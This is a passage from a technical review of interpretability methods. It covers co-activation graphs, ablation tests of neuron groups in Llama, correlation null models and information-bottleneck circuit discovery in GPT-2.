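The z-score is also the edge's weight, although it measures confidence in a link more than the link's strength. Two neurons that each appear on 100,000 prompts, and appear together twice as often as expected, have a z-score of 32. Two average neurons that appear together on 20 prompts, about 16 times as often as expected, have a z-score of only 17. Frequent neurons can therefore still get heavier edges than rare neurons that are much more strongly associated. Seventeen neurons were in the top five on more than 20% of prompts, and the researchers removed these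 "always on" neurons from the groups after clustering.

To find the groups, the researchers ran the Leiden algorithm with the Constant Potts Model at resolutions γ of 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. These values are far above 1 because the edge weights are z-scores, so γ is a threshold for a group's average z-score (counting missing edges as zero) instead of its density. The researchers pooled the groups from all six resolutions and discarded any with more than 128 neurons.

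### Testing the groups by ablation

Shilov and colleagues tested the groups on another ten million prompts from the same mix of sources. For each prompt, they considered only groups with at least one neuron in the top five. They chose a set of layers in which the group has neurons, and set neurons there to zero at the last position. They then computed the KL divergence of the model's original predictions from the new ones. A group explains those layers' contribution if it passes three tests:

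1. **Necessity of the group:** zeroing the group's neurons gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
2. **Necessity of the layers:** zeroing all MLP neurons in the layers, except the always-on ones, gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
3. **Sufficiency:** zeroing the same neurons but keeping the group gives a divergence of at most 0.2.

Without the second test, any group would count as sufficient in layers that don't affect the model's output on the prompt. Suppose the intact model is certain of the next token and the divergence uses natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning. A threshold of 0.7 then corresponds to the token's probability falling from 1 to about 0.5, and a threshold of 0.2 to it falling to about 0.82.

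Sufficiency here means only that a group can support one prediction without the other neurons in its layers. The group can't produce that prediction alone, because the attention heads and all the other layers keep working during the test, as do the chosen layers at earlier positions in the prompt.

| What one group has to explain | Share of held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| At least one layer | 10.3% |
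| At least one layer, with at most 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers | 3.3% |

Some of these successes could be luck, since thousands of groups have a chance to explain each prompt. In a separate experiment with one million prompts, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups within each layer. This preserved the groups' sizes and layers, and how often each neuron occurred. The shuffled groups explained at least one layer on 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups. Most of the coverage therefore depends on which neurons are grouped together. The shuffled groups probably succeeded on some prompts because one influential neuron is sometimes enough to explain a layer.

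The same experiment shows how much the attribution formula matters. Coverage fell to 6.3% when the researchers ranked neurons by gradient alone, and to between 2.5% and 2.7%, slightly below the shuffled groups, when they ranked them by activation alone. Neurons that are highly active on the same prompts are apparently poor candidates for these tests unless one also knows whether their activity affects the output.

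Pooling six resolutions covered 10.3% of prompts, compared with 5.7% for the best single resolution, 256. Adding eight more resolutions would have raised coverage only to 10.4%.

### Six neurons that follow "an"

One group makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel sound after "an". Its six neurons are in six different layers between layer 2 and layer 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model gives "essential" a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial".

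Shilov and colleagues checked the link between the group and the article in both directions. The full group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, of which 99.7% ended in "an". They then took 8,000 random prompts that ended in the article, whether or not the group had passed on them, and measured the effect of ablating different neurons in the six layers.

| Neurons set to zero | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
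|---|---|---|
| The group's six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the group and four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers were usually enough to keep the prediction almost unchanged. Ablating six random neurons had almost no effect. Removing only the group did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons, perhaps because the other neurons in those layers then favour words that don't fit after "an". The group mattered little for a few prompts, including stock phrases such as "to give you an", where the next word is probably "example" anyway.

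To see what each neuron contributes, the researchers tested all 64 subsets of the group on 100 prompts, setting the other neurons in the six layers to zero except for the always-on ones.

| Members kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
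| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can perform most of the group's function on its own, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", because the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace each other. Ablating one neuron at a time would have suggested that none of the six matters. Other groups are less robust. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

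### What the tested groups do and what the search can miss

Most of the groups handle common and fairly simple word choices. Shilov and colleagues had another language model label 5,281 groups from resolution 256 that each explained at least ten prompts. Groups for common phrases such as "each other" made up 42% of the total and covered 31% of the prompts explained by any labelled group. Another 20% of the groups adjusted the probability of a particular token, for example by making "fraction" less likely. Grammar groups made up only 3% of the total but covered 15% of the explained prompts. Groups for retrieval and computation made up about 4% of the total and covered 3% of the prompts. One of these, a group of 42 neurons, supports multiplication. Ablating it changed the model's answer to a prompt ending in "799 = 17 ×" from 47 to 43. The researchers warn that the labels may be inaccurate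 or too broad.

The 10.3% may understate how often small groups of neurons are responsible for a behaviour. The search depends heavily on which prompts go into the graph, and it finds frequent behaviours more easily than rare ones. It also misses groups that work across several positions. In "2+5=", some neurons may read the two numbers as they appear and others may add them at the equals sign, but the method looks only at the equals sign. At each resolution, Leiden also puts each neuron in only one group, even if the neuron has several jobs, and pooling the resolutions only partly solves this.

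The three tests also do not check whether the rest of the model's behaviour survives the removal of a group. The 99.7% figure for "an" suggests that the six neurons specialize but does not prove it, because removing them could also disrupt prompts on which the group fails the sufficiency test, and those prompts would not be counted. The groups are good candidates for functional modules, but the evidence does not establish a double dissociation.

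### Grouping neurons and texts together

Activity alone may work better for finding much larger groups when the only question is which topics they respond to. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) jointly divided the neurons and input texts of three Qwen2.5 models into 5, 10, 15 or 20 modules, with each neuron and each text in exactly one module. They wanted the neurons in a module to be especially active on its texts. For each neuron, they averaged the absolute activation over the tokens of a text, then rescaled the averages so that neurons with different typical activity were comparable.

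Their method maximizes the product of two numbers. One is the average activation A over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module. The other is a balance score:

B = K / Σₖ [ 1/(|Uₖ||Sₖ|) ]

|Uₖ| and |Sₖ| are the numbers of neurons and texts in module k. The algorithm moves each neuron to whichever module gives the highest product, does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves.

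The balance score prevents the algorithm from returning one huge module and several tiny ones, but it also strongly biases the result toward modules of equal size. Suppose there are 100 neurons and 100 texts. Two modules with 50 of each have a balance score of 2,500. If one module has 90 of each and the other has 10, the score is about 198, so the average activation would have to be more than 12 times as high to compensate. If a model had one large module and one small one, the method would probably divide it differently.

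Yu and colleagues compared their method with five standard clustering algorithms, including K-means and spectral clustering. Their method had the highest product for every model and every K. However, the product is their main score, and none of the other algorithms is designed to maximize it. Their search can also start from a K-means division and improve on it. For the largest model divided into five modules, their method's product was 64.6 million, compared with 29.6 million for K-means. Most of the gain came from balance, which nearly doubled, while the average activation rose by only 11%.

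In a second, more independent test, the researchers reduced each text to K numbers, the average activation of each module's neurons. They then trained a simple linear classifier, logistic regression, to predict the text's category from these numbers. There were seven categories, including coding, mathematics and translation, so random guessing would be right 14% of the time. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on 1,400 new texts for the largest model.

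| Modules | Yu and colleagues' method | Best of the five alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| 15 | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 79.9% |

The modules therefore preserve somewhat more information about the kind of text than the alternatives do. The task was relatively easy because Yu and colleagues used only texts that clearly belonged to one category. They also don't report comparing the modules with random groups of neurons or running ablations. A group they label "Algorithmic Programming" is more active on programming problems, but the experiments do not show whether the model needs it to write code. Activation alone gave poor results in the Llama experiment, which is a reason not to assume that the model needs this group, although the groups in that experiment were much smaller.

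### Communities of whole weight matrices

A graph can also link parts much larger than neurons. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) build a graph whose nodes are whole weight matrices, such as the one that computes the queries of all the attention heads in a layer. They studied Llama 2 and two related chat models, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, to see whether the matrices form groups that correspond to human cognitive skills.

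They built the graph in several steps:

1. They took 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had GPT-3.5 pick the skills that each question requires from a list of 53, which ranged from working memory to empathy.
2. For each set of questions, they pruned the model according to an estimate of how much each weight affects the loss. They then recorded what share of each matrix survived, and gave less weight to sets on which pruning changed the accuracy a lot.
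3. They combined the two tables to give each matrix a profile of skills, and linked matrices with strong profiles for the same skills.
4. They ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times and grouped matrices that often ended up together.

A similar graph linked the skills to each other. Its groups did not match the researchers' four categories from cognitive science (memory, executive function, language and social cognition). The adjusted Rand score between the two groupings, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models at every level of pruning.

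The groups of matrices had significantly different mixes of skills, but this is weak evidence for specialization because the edges between matrices already depend on their skills. There were also many edges between the groups. For each matrix, the researchers computed the *participation coefficient*, 1 − Σₛ (kₛ/k)², where k is the matrix's number of edges and kₛ is the number that lead to group s. The coefficient is 0 if all the edges lead to one group and 0.75 if they divide equally among four. Most matrices had a coefficient of at least 0.6.

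To test whether the groups matter for learning, Bhandari and colleagues matched each group with question sets that called for similar skills. They then fine-tuned the models on those questions, training only the matrices in the group, an equal number of other matrices, or all the matrices in the graph. Training the matching group changed the weights the most, but it gave no clear advantage in accuracy over training the other matrices. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy.

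The researchers conclude that skills in these models are spread out rather than located in separate parts. The result is evidence against using such groups to decide which matrices to fine-tune. It is less informative about where the model's existing skills are, because a matrix that had no role in a skill before may still be able to learn it. The comparison was also demanding, since each substitute was a matrix of the same type from one or two layers away and may have had a similar role. A matrix with millions of weights can also serve many skills at once, so small groups of specialized neurons could exist inside it without affecting the result.

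## When does a graph built from activations mislead?

An edge based on activations shows that two units behave alike on a chosen set of inputs. They may behave alike without affecting each other, and units that compute an answer together may show no similarity. The groups found in the graph also depend on the null model, the inputs and several smaller choices that researchers make before they ablate anything.

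### Correlation without shared work

Suppose two units in a language model are both more active in longer sentences. One helps decide when to end the sentence, and the other helps choose between a noun and a pronoun. Each unit's activation is the sentence length plus independent noise. If the length has a variance of 4 and each noise term has a variance of 1, the units have a correlation of 4/5, or 0.8. A correlation graph would probably put them in the same group, even though they do different jobs and ablating one doesn't change the other's activation. If every sentence in the dataset had the same length, the correlation would be zero.

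*Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in genetics, where two genes may be active in the same people only because both respond to temperature or age. The z-score used for the Llama graph doesn't solve this problem because it corrects only for how often each neuron is important.

Correlations also spread from pair to pair. If two units each have a correlation of 0.9 with a third, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62, whether or not they interact. The usual remedy is the *partial correlation*, which takes out the part that a third unit k can account for:

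ρᵢⱼ·ₖ = (ρᵢⱼ − ρᵢₖρⱼₖ) / √[(1 − ρᵢₖ²)(1 − ρⱼₖ²)]

Masuda and colleagues give two examples in which i and j interact only through k. In the first, ρᵢₖ is 0.7, ρⱼₖ is 0.6 and ρᵢⱼ is 0.4, so dropping all correlations below 0.5 removes only the indirect link between i and j. In the second, the correlations are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, so the same threshold also removes the two direct links. The partial correlations between i and j given k are about −0.04 and 0.09, so using partial correlations almost eliminates the indirect link in both examples without a threshold.

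Partial correlation works only if the researcher has measured the common cause, or if some other unit tracks it closely. It can also create links between independent units. If a later unit sums two independent units with equal variance, their partial correlation given that sum is −1, because for any fixed sum one must fall as the other rises.

Even when two groups of units interact, a correlation doesn't show how. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives the example of a 2016 mouse experiment by Li and colleagues. While the mice waited to make a planned movement, activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. Each side might have kept up this activity by itself, the two sides might have backed each other up, or each might have needed the other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the earlier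 pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. The two sides were therefore partly redundant, which silencing only one side could not have shown.

### Shared work without correlation

Suppose two units carry independent random bits, a and b, and a later layer outputs a XOR b, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. The covariance of a and b is zero, and so is their mutual information. Knowing one bit doesn't help predict the output, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two bits together determine the output, so the pair carries 1 bit of information about it.

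No graph of pairwise similarity between activations can show this. It has no edge between a and b, whether the edges measure correlation or mutual information. Adding the output as a third node doesn't help, because it is independent of each bit. Ablation, however, does reveal the interaction:

| a | b | Output | a set to zero | b set to zero | Both set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
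| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the two units contributed separately to the output, ablating both would change it by the sum of their individual effects. In the last row, ablating either unit alone raises the output by 1, but ablating both leaves it unchanged.

The loss Hessian can also detect the pair, depending on how the later layer computes the answer. If the layer computes a + b − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) and the loss is squared error, the Hessian entry for a and b is 2 (taking a ReLU's slope to be 0 at its threshold, as software usually does). If the layer instead computes a + b − 2ab by multiplying the two activations, the second derivative is 2 on two of the four inputs and −2 on the other two. Lange and colleagues average over the inputs before taking the absolute value, so they get zero. Taking the absolute value for each input first would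 preserve the edge.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that units can be independent in pairs but dependent as a group, and call such cases pathological. They did not test whole groups for dependence, partly because the results of such tests are sensitive to group size. Exact XOR with evenly balanced bits is indeed an extreme case. If the input bits a and b are each 1 only a tenth of the time, each has a correlation of 0.62 with the output, so a graph that includes the output could link them through it, but would have no edge directly between them.

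### A null model for correlations

The chance term in Q comes from rejoining a graph's edges at random, which doesn't make sense for correlations. MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, work out what it means if one applies it anyway. The expected weight between units i and j becomes

Corr(Xᵢ, X_tot) × Corr(Xⱼ, X_tot)

where Xᵢ is the activation of unit i, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and X_tot is the sum over all units. Q therefore rewards pairs that correlate more with each other than their correlations with the total would suggest. If we want to know whether units are more correlated than independent ones, the expected correlation should simply be zero.

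The error is worst when the groups have different sizes. MacMahon and Garlaschelli consider 1,000 signals in eight groups that range from 4 to 502 signals, with a correlation of 1 inside each group and 0 between groups. In the largest group, Q's expected correlation is 0.75, so each pair of signals adds only 0.25 to the score before scaling. In the smallest group, the expected correlation is almost zero, so each pair adds nearly 1. The largest group is therefore the hardest to detect once there is noise. A resolution parameter can't correct this, because it multiplies all the expected values by the same number.

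Their replacement uses *random matrix theory*, which predicts the eigenvalues that a correlation matrix would have if all the signals were independent. For N units and K inputs, with K larger than N, nearly all the eigenvalues should lie below

λ₊ = (1 + √(N/K))²

The method has four steps:

1. Compute the signed correlation matrix and its eigenvalues.
2. Remove the part of the matrix that belongs to eigenvalues up to λ₊, which is mostly noise.
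3. If there is one very large eigenvalue that reflects a factor common to all units, remove its part too.
4. Search for the groups with the largest total of the remaining correlations inside them.

MacMahon and Garlaschelli tested this on the daily returns of 445 American stocks over 2,500 trading days. Ordinary Q put all the stocks in one group. So did a null model with no correlation, because the whole market tends to rise and fall together. For independent stocks, λ₊ would be about 2, but the largest eigenvalue was about 175, or 39% of the total variance. After removing this common factor and the noise, the method found five groups. Energy stocks were together in one, financial stocks in another and information technology stocks in a third.

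A neural network may also have a common factor. For example, bright pictures might raise most of the activations in a layer. Networks have an advantage over stock markets because researchers can usually run enough inputs to make K larger than N. But the third step is risky if the largest eigenvalue comes from a real group that dominates the layer, and MacMahon and Garlaschelli admit that this eigenvalue does not always represent a common factor. The method also wouldn't separate the two units that follow sentence length, because a cause that affects only some of the units looks just like a group.

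Other researchers have reached different conclusions by changing the null model. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) introduces one that keeps each node's total correlation. Using MacMahon and Garlaschelli's model with the common factor removed, the researchers found no significant groups in any of their five datasets. But with another existing null model, they found significant groups in every matrix they had generated from their own null model, so they rejected the existing model as unsuitable for community detection.

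### Inputs, thresholds and signs

The choice of inputs matters because both common causes and real interactions can vary between datasets. The search for neuron groups in Llama, for instance, finds frequent behaviours more easily than rare ones. Few studies seem to have directly measured how much activation clusters in artificial networks change with the dataset. In psychology, Masuda and colleagues report that graphs of symptoms that occur together reproduce poorly from one sample of people to the next.

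Too few inputs can also produce false edges. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, which make about 103 million pairs. If all the neurons were independent and their activations roughly followed a normal distribution, about 160,000 pairs would still have a correlation above 0.1 or below -0.1 across 1,000 inputs. A graph connecting those pairs would have an average of 22 false edges per neuron. Masuda and colleagues add that thresholding correlations tends to produce too many triangles, even for independent data, so tight clusters in such a graph are weak evidence of structure.

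There is no agreed way to choose the threshold, and a single one can hide whole groups. If one group has internal correlations of 0.7 and another has 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 removes all the links within the second, even if its units have almost no correlation with the rest of the network. Almog, Buijink and colleagues (2017), in *Uncovering functional brain signature via random matrix theory*, found a similar problem in recordings from real neurons. They measured the activity of a gene in cells of the mouse brain's internal clock every hour for at least three days. At every threshold, the standard approach gave one large cluster and some isolated cells. A version of the random-matrix method found two groups, which resembled a known division of the area into a core and a shell.

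Thresholds also complicate comparisons between networks. If one network has stronger correlations overall, the same threshold gives it more edges, which affects many other measurements. Keeping the same share of edges in both networks avoids this but admits weaker, less reliable edges in the network with weaker correlations. Masuda and colleagues cite a study of brain scans by Wang and colleagues that tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5. The brain networks of children with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder differed somewhat from those of other children over a wide range of thresholds, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of two measures, and only in part of the range. Using the correlations as edge weights avoids a threshold but keeps all the weak and noisy edges.

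Researchers must also decide how to handle negative correlations. Taking absolute values puts two units with a correlation of −0.9 in the same group, while keeping the signs tends to separate them. Almog and colleagues prefer to keep the signs, since groups of neurons that are active at opposite times may have different roles. But they show that ordinary ways of adapting Q to signed correlations can fail. In a test with 300 artificial signals in three negatively correlated groups, one such method merged everything into a single group, while theirs recovered all three. Three signals can't all have correlations below −0.5 with each other, so sets of three mutually negatively correlated signals are rare. A null model that ignores this overestimates how common they should be, and their absence is then counted as evidence that the signals belong together.

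In an artificial network, the choice between signed and absolute correlations depends partly on the activation function. Reversing the sign of a tanh unit's bias and of every weight into and out of the unit leaves the network's output unchanged but reverses the unit's correlations with all other units. A signed graph would therefore depend on arbitrary signs, so absolute values make more sense for tanh units. ReLU units do not have this symmetry. Absolute values also have a drawback, because chance correlations no longer average out to zero. With 1,000 inputs, independent units have an average absolute correlation of about 0.025.

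Normalization seems to matter less than the choice of similarity measure, at least in the small image classifiers that Lange and colleagues trained. Normalizing a measure usually changed the groups little. Switching between covariances and gradients changed them moderately, and switching between upstream and downstream measures changed them more. Stronger penalties on the weights made normalization more important for the downstream measures.

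### Units that belong to several groups

Most community detection algorithms return a *partition*, which puts every unit in exactly one group. Suppose that units A, B and C do one job and units C, D and E do another, and that the graph consists of two triangles that meet at C. Modularity Q is 1/9 whether C is grouped with A and B or with D and E, so the algorithm has to choose arbitrarily, and either choice leaves one job's group without C.

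One remedy is to let a unit belong partly to several groups. If C belongs half to each, Q rises from 1/9 to 1/6. Lange and colleagues also found cases where divided membership gave the highest Q, but their experiments used only undivided groups.

*Link clustering*, which Yong-Yeol Ahn, James Bagrow and Sune Lehmann introduced in 2010, groups edges instead of nodes. A unit then belongs to every group that contains one of its edges. To measure the similarity of two edges that share a node, the method forms a set from the node at the other end of each edge and that node's neighbours. It then divides the number of nodes the two sets share by the number of distinct nodes in the two sets combined.

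For the edges AC and BC, both sets are {A, B, C}, so the similarity is 1. For AB and AC, it is 3/5. For AC and CD, the sets are {A, B, C} and {C, D, E}, so the similarity is 1/5. Joining edges with a similarity above 0.4 therefore puts each triangle's edges in their own group, and C belongs to both groups.

Link clustering takes a lot of computation on graphs of activations because nearly every pair of units has some correlation. Without a threshold, one layer of Llama would have about 103 million edges and 1.5 trillion pairs of edges that share a node. All the neighbourhoods would also be the same unless the method used the edge weights. Each edge still belongs to only one group, so link clustering can't fully represent a pair of units that contributes to two different functions. Pooling partitions at several resolutions, as Shilov and colleagues do, produces overlapping groups with less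 computation.

Overlap also makes the groups harder to test. Ablating A, B and C damages both jobs, so the usual test for a double dissociation fails even if the groups are correct. A better test is to ablate A and B together, D and E together, and C alone. The first two ablations should each affect one job, and the third should affect both.

### When ablation contradicts activity

Saha and colleagues directly tested groups of units chosen by activity, although they did not use community detection. Their recurrent networks learned, among other tasks, to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus and to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The researchers compared how much each unit's activity varied during these two tasks. In networks with tanh units, 30% of the units appeared to specialize in one task. But ablating the two sets of units selected this way produced no double dissociation,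 because damage to the other task outweighed any selective effect.

The same comparison worked well in networks with softplus units, so activity is not always a poor guide. But the ablation experiments described earlier, by Hod and colleagues on image classifiers and Shilov and colleagues on Llama, are also reasons to doubt groups based on activity alone.

The method of ablation can also affect the conclusion. Setting a neuron to zero can reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to its function if zero is outside its normal range, so Han and colleagues instead substitute the neuron's activation on an alternative input. Zeroing is less of a problem for a ReLU unit that often outputs zero anyway, but zeroing a whole group of such units at once may still put the network in an unusual state.

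### A checklist for reading an activation graph

- **Inputs:** Which inputs did the researchers use, and do the groups reappear on a separate set? There should be many more inputs than units if the edges are correlations.
- **Common causes:** Could sentence length, brightness, topic or position in the text explain the edges? See whether the groups survive when that factor is held constant.
- **Edges:** Do they measure similar activity or similar effects on the output? Similar activity alone says little about shared work.
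- **Null model:** Was it designed for correlations, and does the same search find groups in activations shuffled separately for each unit?
- **Settings:** Do the groups survive other thresholds and resolutions, and a different treatment of negative correlations?
- **Overlap:** Did the algorithm force every unit into one group?
- **Ablation:** Did the researchers ablate whole groups as well as single units, compare them with random groups of the same size, and check that other jobs survived?

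## How does the information bottleneck select a part of a network?

Unlike community detection, the information bottleneck starts from a chosen task and looks for the least information sufficient to perform it. To select heads or neurons this way, one adds an adjustable amount of noise to each and keeps those that must stay free of noise for the network to perform the task.

### The trade-off between compression and relevance

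*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) uses recorded speech as an example. A transcript takes far fewer bits than the recording and preserves the words, but it is little help in identifying the speaker, so whether a compression is good depends on what it has to preserve. The standard theory of compression requires a formula for how bad each error is, and nobody has the correct one for sounds. Instead of this formula, the information bottleneck requires a relevance variable Y, such as the words or the speaker's identity.

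If X is the original signal and Z is the compressed description, the method looks for the Z that minimizes

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term is a penalty equal to the number of bits Z keeps about X. The second is the number of bits Z provides about Y, multiplied by β, which sets how many bits about X are worth keeping for one bit about Y. Since Z depends only on X, it can't contain more information about Y than X does.

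Suppose X is the result of two fair coin flips. Y consists of the first flip and a report of the second that is correct three times in four. The report shares 0.19 bits of information with the second flip. The table compares three possible descriptions, and the lowest value in each of the last three columns marks the best description for that β.

| Z contains | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
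|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the first flip | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −9 |
| both flips | 2 | 1.19 | 1.4 | −0.4 | −9.9 |

The first flip is worth keeping once β is above 1. Keeping the second takes just as many bits but adds little information about Y, so it is worth keeping in full only when β is above 5.3. Z can also be random, and a noisy version of the second flip is worth keeping once β is above 4. There is no correct value of β, and researchers usually try several to see which information matters most for the task.

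Tishby and colleagues also derive what the best description looks like. It assigns an input x to a description z with a probability proportional to

p(z) × exp(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)))

The exponent contains the KL divergence between the distribution of Y given x and the distribution of Y given z. Inputs that give the same distribution over Y therefore get the same description, even if they differ in other ways. An algorithm can find such a solution by updating the probabilities in turn, but it requires knowledge of how often each x occurs with each y. Estimating this is feasible for a short list of inputs but not for the activations of a large network.

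### Why large networks need noise and a bound

Inside a trained network, X is a set of activations and Z is the version that later layers receive, which is normally identical to X. An activation is a continuous number, which in theory can carry unlimited information if it arrives exactly. This is one source of the disputes about measuring information in networks, and it means there is nothing to compress until one adds noise.

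A common solution is a *noise gate*, which replaces an activation h with

λh + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise with the same average and variance as h. At λ = 1 the unit works as usual, and at λ = 0 the next layer receives only noise. The gate is therefore a form of ablation that one can apply by degrees. If h follows a normal distribution, the gate passes

½ log₂(1 + λ²/(1 − λ)²)

bits, where the fraction is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise.

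| λ | Signal variance / noise variance | Bits passed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 3.18 | 3.19 |
| 0.99 | 9,801 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

The last column matters because the exact formula applies only to a single, normally distributed activation. For a whole layer, one would have to know how the noisy activations are distributed over all inputs, which requires an integral that nobody can compute. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, use a *variational bound* instead. They replace the true distribution P(Z) with a simple one, Q(Z), in which every activation is normal and independent of the others. For any choice of Q,

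I(h;Z) = average of D(P(Z|h)‖Q(Z)) − D(P(Z)‖Q(Z))

The last term can't be negative, so the average before it is at least as large as the true information. This average is easy to compute because it compares two normal distributions, and minimizing it limits the information that passes.

The bound is too high whenever Q is wrong. In the table, it is too high because Q has the variance of the original activation, while the mixture has less variance (half as much at λ = 0.5). In a real layer, units that duplicate each other add to the excess, because the bound counts their shared information twice.

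The relevance term needs a bound as well, and the network's prediction error supplies one. If the label has an entropy of 1 bit and the network predicts it from Z with an average cross-entropy of 0.3 bits, Z must contain at least 0.7 bits about the label. One can therefore minimize

prediction error + β × upper bound on the information passed

Here β multiplies the compression term, so a larger β means more compression, the opposite of its effect in the original formula. The thresholds of 1 and 5.3 in the coin example become 1 and 0.19. Many papers on neural networks use this version.

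### From regions of a picture to heads and edges

Schulz and colleagues used noise gates to find which regions of a photograph an image classifier needs. They put a gate on every activation in one layer and kept the network's weights fixed. For each photograph, they started with nearly open gates (λ = 0.993) and adjusted them over ten steps to minimize the combined loss. They then summed the bound over the channels at each position to get a map in bits. In a picture of monkeys, the faces got up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree got almost none.

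They tested the maps on 11,849 photographs with a known box around the main object. If the box contained n pixels, they took the n pixels with the highest scores and counted how many were inside it. With the classifier ResNet-50, 62% of these pixels were inside the box, compared with 47% for the best alternative method and 17% for random scores. The method's advantage was much smaller in another test, where they covered parts of each photograph in order of score and measured how fast the classifier failed.

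A score of zero guarantees that the classifier can do without the region, but the classifier may still use the region when it is present. If a photograph contains two dogs, either may be enough to recognize the class, and the method may replace the other with noise. The selected regions are sufficient for the answer, but not all of them are necessary.

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, apply the same gates to the parts of a language model. Their gates stay the same for every prompt in a task, so the result describes the task and not a single input. They have two versions:

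- **Node gates** add noise to the output of each attention head, with one λ per head.
- **Edge gates** add noise to each connection separately. Each pair of components that communicates through the residual stream has its own λ, so one head can send a clean signal to one reader and mostly noise to another.

Training adjusts all the gates together, with the model's weights frozen, to minimize a loss with two terms. One is the KL divergence of the original model's predictions from those of the noisy model. The relevance variable is therefore the model's own output, right or wrong. The other term is β times the bound on the information that passes. For a single activation with an average of μ and a variance of σ², the bound is

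−ln(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² − 1]/2 + λ²(h − μ)²/(2σ²)

in natural units, or nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). This formula comes from the paper's appendix. The shortened version in the main text can't be right, because it takes the logarithm of a negative number and squares sums where it should add squares.

Averaged over the inputs, (h − μ)² equals σ², so the longer formula becomes −ln(1 − λ) − λ + λ². This is the upper bound in the table, and it depends only on λ. The information term therefore penalizes an open gate equally whether its head carries useful information or nothing relevant, and the match with the original predictions has to determine which heads are worth keeping open. In the method for photographs, by contrast, the gates can differ from picture to picture, and passing on an unusual activation is penalized more than passing on a typical one.

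After training, Bian and colleagues keep the heads or edges with the largest λ, up to a number they choose. These form the circuit.

### What IBCircuit found in GPT-2

Bian and colleagues tested the method on two tasks that earlier researchers had analysed in GPT-2 small. In *indirect object identification*, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In *Greater-Than*, it reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41.

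The IBCircuit paper compares its method with several alternatives. *ACDC* works backwards from the output and removes each connection that makes little difference. *Attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component. *Subnetwork probing* learns a mask that switches components on or off. Each circuit was tested by replacing the activations of everything outside it with activations from altered prompts, such as ones with different names. IBCircuit doesn't need such prompts to find a circuit, but the test still uses them.

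For circuits of attention heads, the results depended on the task. On indirect object identification, IBCircuit best recovered the heads that earlier researchers had identified. Its small circuits also gave the correct name a larger lead over the wrong one than the other methods' did, but the other methods had larger leads with more than 90 of the model's 144 heads. On Greater-Than, ACDC recovered the known heads better and found better small circuits, but the two methods performed about equally with more than 70 heads. Bian and colleagues suggest that Greater-Than is harder for their method because it has many correct answers.

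IBCircuit did better with edges, outperforming the alternatives on both tasks. The paper also tests it on indirect object identification in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and about 2.2 million edges. With 30,000 to 70,000 edges, or 1.3% to 3.1% of the total, its circuits favored the correct name by a larger margin than circuits from the edge version of attribution patching. The method can therefore handle a larger model, but a circuit with 30,000 edges is too large for a person to read.

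Training without the information term made the node circuits for indirect object identification only slightly worse at recovering the known heads, while training with only that term made them far worse. This is expected, since a uniform penalty doesn't distinguish useful heads from useless ones. The form of the penalty still seems to matter. On Greater-Than, replacing the information term with the penalty from subnetwork probing gave clearly worse circuits, except when they had fewer than 20 heads.

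Another objection, from Murphy (2026) in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, is that adding bottlenecks to a trained network tests it under conditions that didn't occur in training. A head may look essential because replacing its output with noise disrupts later layers, even if replacing it with the head's average activation would not.

### Masks with a sparsity penalty

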